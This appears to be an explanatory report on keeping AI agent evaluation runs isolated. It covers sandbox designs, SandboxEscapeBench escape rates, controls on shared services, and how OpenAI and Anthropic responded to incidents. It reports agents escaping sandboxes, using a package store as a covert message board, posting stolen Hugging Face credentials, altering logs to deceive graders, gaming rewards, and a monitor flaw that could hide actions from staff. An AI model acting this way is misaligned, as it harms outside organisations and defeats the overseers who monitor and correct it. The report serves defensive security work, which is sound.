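Agents in separate evaluation runs don't need to read each other's output, so their operator can try to remove all channels between them instead of controlling what passes through them. An agent can reach another run by breaking out of its sandbox onto the underlying machine, which may also host the other run, or by using a service that both sandboxes can reach. At OpenAI, agents were using a shared service as a message board about eight weeks before one first took over a machine that hosted its sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the message board.

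### What a sandbox shares with its host

Programs use system calls to request files, memory and network connections from the operating system's kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can gain the same control. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel the agent's code can reach.

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel allows to see only some of the machine's files, processes and network connections. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel. They start quickly and use little extra memory, but an agent can escape through a flaw in the kernel or the software that manages containers, or through a configuration mistake that gives a container more privileges than it needs.

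gVisor is a user-space kernel, a program that imitates the Linux kernel without having the real kernel's privileges. It answers most system calls itself and passes only a limited set of requests to the host. An agent therefore has to defeat the imitation and then find a flaw in the small part of the host's kernel that remains exposed. Each intercepted call takes extra work, so the slowdown depends on the job. A long calculation makes few system calls, whereas compiling software opens a great many files. Some programs also need kernel features that the imitation lacks.

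A micro virtual machine, such as one run by the program Firecracker, has its own kernel. The processor and a program called a hypervisor separate it from the host, and it reaches the outside through a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. An agent that takes full control of this kernel is still inside the virtual machine and needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the simulated devices or the processor to get out. Each extra kernel uses memory and takes time to start.

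*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies serving models at very large scale typically use micro virtual machines or user-space kernels. Much open-source agent software uses ordinary Docker containers, which are faster and more compatible. Containers are a poor choice for agents working on ExploitGym, because 193 of its tasks involve exploiting the Linux kernel, which is what confines a container.

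Even micro virtual machines on one host share its processor and disk, so an agent in one may be able to detect from timing when another is busy. Only separate physical machines would close this timing channel completely, but for most operators it matters far less than shared storage.

### How often models escape from containers

Marchand and colleagues, most of them at AISI, built SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can break out of containers. It has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers deliberately added. Four of the weaknesses are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight are in the software or settings used to run a single container, and six are in the kernel. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. The agent proves it has escaped by reading a flag stored in the virtual machine.

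The researchers told each model that it was in a container and had to escape, but not which weakness was present. They ran every task five times, for a planned total of 90 runs per model. The original tests allowed 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run, and later tests of newer models allowed 100 million.

| Model | Tokens allowed per run | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
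| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |

The last four rates are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming 90 runs per model. Mythos Preview failed 14 times but solved every task at least once. In the original tests, no model solved any task at the two hardest of the five difficulty levels.

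The newer models had 40 times as many tokens, so the table overstates how much the models themselves improved. Each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by a roughly similar amount. Many of the original runs cost only about a dollar.

These rates do not measure how often an agent would escape from a well-maintained container, because every container in the test had a known flaw and nobody was watching for intrusions. Nor do they measure how often an agent would try to escape without being told to, since the researchers instructed it to try. The test excluded attacks on the hypervisor, so it does not measure how containers compare with virtual machines. Marchand and colleagues conclude that developers should treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default.

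Configuration mistakes are easy to make even when people try to avoid them. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left in the surrounding virtual machine.

Even a low escape rate can make an escape likely over many runs. If one run in 1,000 escaped and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one escape in 1,200 runs would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If the agents could also communicate, the first to escape could help the others do the same. Marchand and colleagues tested something similar by telling models which weakness was present. Claude Opus 4.5 then succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, though GPT-5 improved little except with very small budgets. A message from another agent describing a flaw would give the same kind of hint, so blocking communication between runs may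 also make each sandbox harder to escape.

In the longer runs, agents often crashed their own sandboxes while attempting an exploit. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures and in 47% to 65% of the other three models' failures. Some crashes, typically after attacks on the kernel, took down the whole virtual machine. If several runs share a virtual machine, one agent could accidentally end them all.

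Escape benchmarks test one agent against its own environment. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers SandboxEval, which checks an open-source testing framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access. An agent that fails to escape in every such test could still leave a note for another agent in a package store.

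A test of separation needs two runs. An operator could give a long random string to one agent, tell it to pass the string on, and tell an agent in another run to find it. Nobody could guess the string, so a correct answer would prove that a channel existed. If 300 such pairs all failed, the operator could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar pairs would succeed. This would be a demanding test because both agents would be trying to communicate, whereas in July the first agent to leave a note did not know whether anyone would read it.

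### Controls on shared services

The controls below stop different forms of steering, so an operator that wants to close every channel between agents needs most of them. The entries are based on how each control works, because no published experiment has compared the controls.

| Control | Steering it stops | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One credential per run | Acting under another run's identity | Issuing and cancelling a credential for every run | Whatever the credential permits, including posting messages |
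| Read-only package snapshot | Notes, files and altered packages left in the store | Software that nobody anticipated is missing | Packages that were already malicious |
| Separate cache per run | A substituted image or page reaching another run | Repeated downloads and more storage | Changes to the source that fills the caches |
| No view of other runs' requests | Clues from what other agents search for or install | Staff need separate tools to trace faults | Differences in response time |
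| Outbound traffic denied at two layers | Message boards and shared accounts on public websites | Agents cannot use live web pages | Services inside the operator's own network |
| Destruction of state after each run | Keys, notes and code left for later agents | Rebuilding, and preserving evidence first | Contact between runs that overlap in time |
| Logs that agents cannot read or change | Altered records, and notes left in logs | Separate storage and access rules | Text that steers whoever later reads the logs |

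Giving each agent run its own credential lets the operator see which run posted a message and cut off that run alone, though it does not stop the agent from posting. The service also has to refuse anonymous requests, which OpenAI's rebuilt package store did not do. A small program outside the sandbox can add the credential to each permitted request, so that the agent never holds it and cannot copy it or pass it on. If agents have to hold credentials, the service can accept each one only from the sandbox it was issued to, so that a peer could not use a copy.

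To make a package snapshot, the operator installs the software that the tasks need, records a cryptographic fingerprint of every file and gives each sandbox a read-only view of the result. Each run can write its changes to a private layer on top. No run can change the snapshot itself, so one agent cannot use it to pass output to another. Sharing the snapshot also saves storage. If it takes up 20 GB and each of 1,200 runs changes 200 MB, one snapshot with private layers would need 260 GB, whereas full copies would need 24 TB.

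If staff add a missing package whenever an agent asks for one, the agent's requests change which packages other runs can use, and a series of requests could pass information to those runs. The operator can avoid this by collecting requests and updating the package snapshot only between evaluations. An agent that needs a missing package would then fail its task, but staff could rerun the task after the update.

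Separate caches use more bandwidth than a snapshot because every run downloads the same material again. If each of 1,200 runs needs the same 5 GB image, separate caches would download 6 TB, compared with 5 GB for a shared one. Filling a shared cache in advance and making it read-only avoids most of these downloads. It also removes a timing channel that exists when a cache fills on demand, where a run can infer from a fast response that another run has already requested the same item.

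Outbound traffic needs two layers of control because either can fail. If each had a 1% chance of being misconfigured and the failures were independent, both would fail together only 0.01% of the time. The failures are not independent if the layers share software, a settings file or an administrator account, because one mistake or stolen password could then disable both. Both layers also have to cover the services that a sandbox can reach, or an agent can get out through one of those services, as happened in July.

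Destroying state means deleting disks, caches, accounts and keys, including any that agents created. Investigators may need this material, so the operator should first copy it to a place that no agent can reach. During training, the model's parameters can also carry learned behavior, such as improvising channels, from one run to the next, and deleting files cannot undo that learning.

Undoing a habit learned in training means returning to an earlier copy of the model. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic was trying to stop the model from gaming its rewards, but the same method could remove a habit of leaving notes for other agents if staff noticed it early enough.

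Some evidence suggests that protected logs work. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to deceive the automated grader by erasing or altering their own outputs and message records, but none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. Triage agents cannot have the same protection because they have to read logs, so teams of them need the controls on message content instead.

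### OpenAI's changes after 20 July

OpenAI began changing its research infrastructure on 20 July, when it realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Its technical report of 26 August lists further measures under "Changes made", although the text often describes work still under way. The last column below is an assessment of how each change affects contact between runs.

| Change | Status on 26 August | Effect on channels between runs |
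|---|---|---|
| A micro virtual machine for every research sandbox | Required since 20 July | Makes it harder to reach a neighbour through the host |
| Removal of Artifactory from the research sandboxes | Done | Removes the message board and the main way out |
| Deletion of private links between sandboxes and WebCache | Done | Removes a path to another shared service |
| Outbound traffic only to approved destinations | All traffic denied at first; lasting rules being introduced | Leaves fewer outside sites where agents could meet |
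| Separate network controls for the sandbox and the cluster | Described as in force for high-risk work | Limits what one failure can open |
| Isolation or replacement of remaining shared services | Under way | Depends on which services remain |
| Tripwires and automated probes | Being added | Detects a channel but does not close it |
| A tool to stop evaluations across the company | In development | Shortens the time that a channel can operate |

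Removing Artifactory did the most to separate runs, because agents could still write to it after the fixes of early July. OpenAI also stopped all use of the model that had driven the attack and locked away its parameters.

High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for particular workflows. OpenAI does not specify in the technical report whether each run gets its own cache. If runs share a cache that fills on demand, they are still connected through it, and agents showed in July that they could put a false image into such a cache.

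Tripwires could help find channels between runs. A tripwire is a decoy, such as a fake password, that no legitimate job would use, so any use of it raises an alarm. An operator could put a different fake password in each sandbox. If an agent tried a password that existed only in another sandbox, the operator would know that information had passed between the two. OpenAI has not said that it uses tripwires in this way.

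### The September escape and the tests that followed

In September, less than a month after OpenAI described its new controls, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient.

According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), the model escaped to the internet through a loophole in DNS, the system that translates internet names into network addresses. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. This is not a known case of steering, but the delay would matter just as much for steering, because the main board in July held more than 1,000 messages within three hours.

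OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it cut its training environments off from the internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in services that OpenAI runs. These flaws and mistakes let the agents leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

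The agents also found ways to communicate across isolation boundaries. OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, has separate headings for communication across isolated tasks and escapes from hardened virtual machines. This is the most relevant test so far because OpenAI was looking for channels between tasks as well as routes to the internet. The test shows that stronger sandboxes and tighter networks had still not fully separated the runs about two months after the incident that prompted them.

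OpenAI responded with patches and tighter network restrictions, but it is unclear how well the repaired system would hold. In early July, OpenAI had also blocked the routes it knew about, and agents found new ones within two days. The work during the September pause was more thorough because OpenAI looked for further routes before agents in ordinary runs could use them. However, that search found several flaws, which suggests that others may remain.

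In the tests, OpenAI did not find a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This result does not rule out routes that take more effort, and it does not cover channels between runs that stay inside OpenAI's network.

Installing every official update on the day it came out would not have removed one of the flaws. It was in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, including Envoy, a program that routes network traffic. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February. Nobody then knew that the bug was a security problem, and no new version had been released.

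OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. METR and Redwood Research published an outside review on 22 October, but it covered OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, not the new sandboxes and networks.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. A partner had left internet access open by mistake, and Anthropic's models reached real organisations through it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused its external cyber evaluations and, more briefly, its internal ones, and had resumed both by the end of August.

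Anthropic has moved high-risk internal cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also has its pre-release models try to escape from its virtual machines so it can fix the weaknesses they find. It does not report how often they escape.

Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach a forbidden outside resource, but found several misconfigurations that models had used. Anthropic was searching for escapes and configuration errors, so it might have missed any agents that left notes for each other.

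Some of Anthropic's earlier work is more relevant to preventing one agent from steering another. Starting in April, the company set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, required internal services to check each other's identity, and retired some shared services. These measures did not cover the outside companies that ran evaluations for it.

Anthropic now asks those companies to follow these practices. By default, a sandbox should have no internet access and only one outside connection, to the model. The keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Testers should check the configuration before every evaluation and first have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

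Anthropic does not mention contact between runs in these practices, but following them would prevent most of it. A sandbox that can reach only the model shares no package store, cache or public website with other sandboxes. Two runs could still affect each other through the host, or through the model's service if it let one run save something another could retrieve. The practices are stricter on this point than OpenAI's August plan, which allows some high-risk work to use a cached internet service.

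Testers should also give agents fewer reasons to look for a channel by confirming that each task has a solution and by phrasing limits as instructions instead of claims about the environment. A claim such as "You do not have internet access" may turn out to be false. In a later account of its incidents, Anthropic reports that it has added a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise, with no permitted solution, to its pre-release tests to measure what a model does when it is stuck. The exercise would also test steering if testers gave some of the stuck agents a message from a peer.

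### What isolation costs

The published figures cover isolation together with other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. OpenAI describes "substantial engineering effort, at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but that effort also included monitoring and changes to training. In their August accounts, neither company reports how much extra computing stronger sandboxes need or how they affect evaluation scores.

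If a model scored lower after its operator isolated the runs, the drop would be hard to interpret. The model might have lost a tool that it legitimately needed, or its earlier score might have included help from other runs, in which case the lower score would be the correct one. The operator could distinguish between these explanations by giving the isolated agents every package that the earlier runs had installed and checking whether the scores recovered.

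Some critics doubt that the shared services were worth having. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the vendor LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that sandboxed agents did not need access to a caching proxy. This criticism is fairer for ExploitGym than for general training, where some tasks depend on current web pages.

Refusing anonymous requests and removing permission to write to the package store address the channel that agents used first. These controls take the least computing, and agents that only install software could still do their work. Micro virtual machines need more memory and start-up time but still let agents do the same work. Cutting off the internet is the most restrictive step because it rules out some tasks. An operator with limited resources could therefore begin with permissions and reserve the strictest isolation for agents with strong hacking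 skills or disabled safeguards.

### Official guidance

Government guidance is clearer about separating an agent from its host than about separating agents from each other. Marchand and colleagues cite 2022 and 2024 advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which warns that standard containers are generally not a strong security boundary on their own. The Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges.

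That advice warned about containers before SandboxEscapeBench, whose results support the warning. But following the advice would have prevented the first message board only if the operator had counted write access to the package store as an unnecessary privilege.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing guidance for securing AI systems. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines a control overlay as a fully specified set of security controls adapted to a particular use. The proposed uses include single-agent and multi-agent systems. NIST intends the overlays to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Integrity is the most relevant to preventing one agent from steering another.

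Separate overlays for single-agent and multi-agent use could leave a gap. OpenAI's July evaluation ran many agents that were each supposed to work alone. An operator planning a similar evaluation might reasonably choose the single-agent overlay, but the runs became a multi-agent system as soon as they found a shared store. The single-agent overlay would therefore need to require separation between runs, and the multi-agent overlay would need rules for what authorised teammates may send each other. The concept paper only describes proposed uses, so it does not yet include either requirement.

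Anthropic's practices for its partners are more specific than either government's guidance. They are based on incidents, not controlled tests, and bind only the organisations that agree to them.

### Detection when isolation fails

Monitoring can limit the damage from a channel that nobody knew about. OpenAI now requires automated review of the chain of thought in all training and evaluation runs that use tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Those monitors had been improved with knowledge of the incident, so they might do less well against a new kind of incident.

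OpenAI also plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a formal reason to escalate an alert. In June, staff saw the message board and let the evaluation continue. Under the new rules for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before anyone stops a run. That may be too slow to stop a message from spreading. On 11 July, stolen credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after an agent first read secrets from Hugging Face's server.

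Anthropic's monitor is faster because it blocks actions before they run, ends the task and then alerts a person. It checks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. The monitor might not catch an agent that creates an oddly named directory in a store it is allowed to use.

Agents may also evade the monitors. METR and Redwood Research discovered a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the two evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
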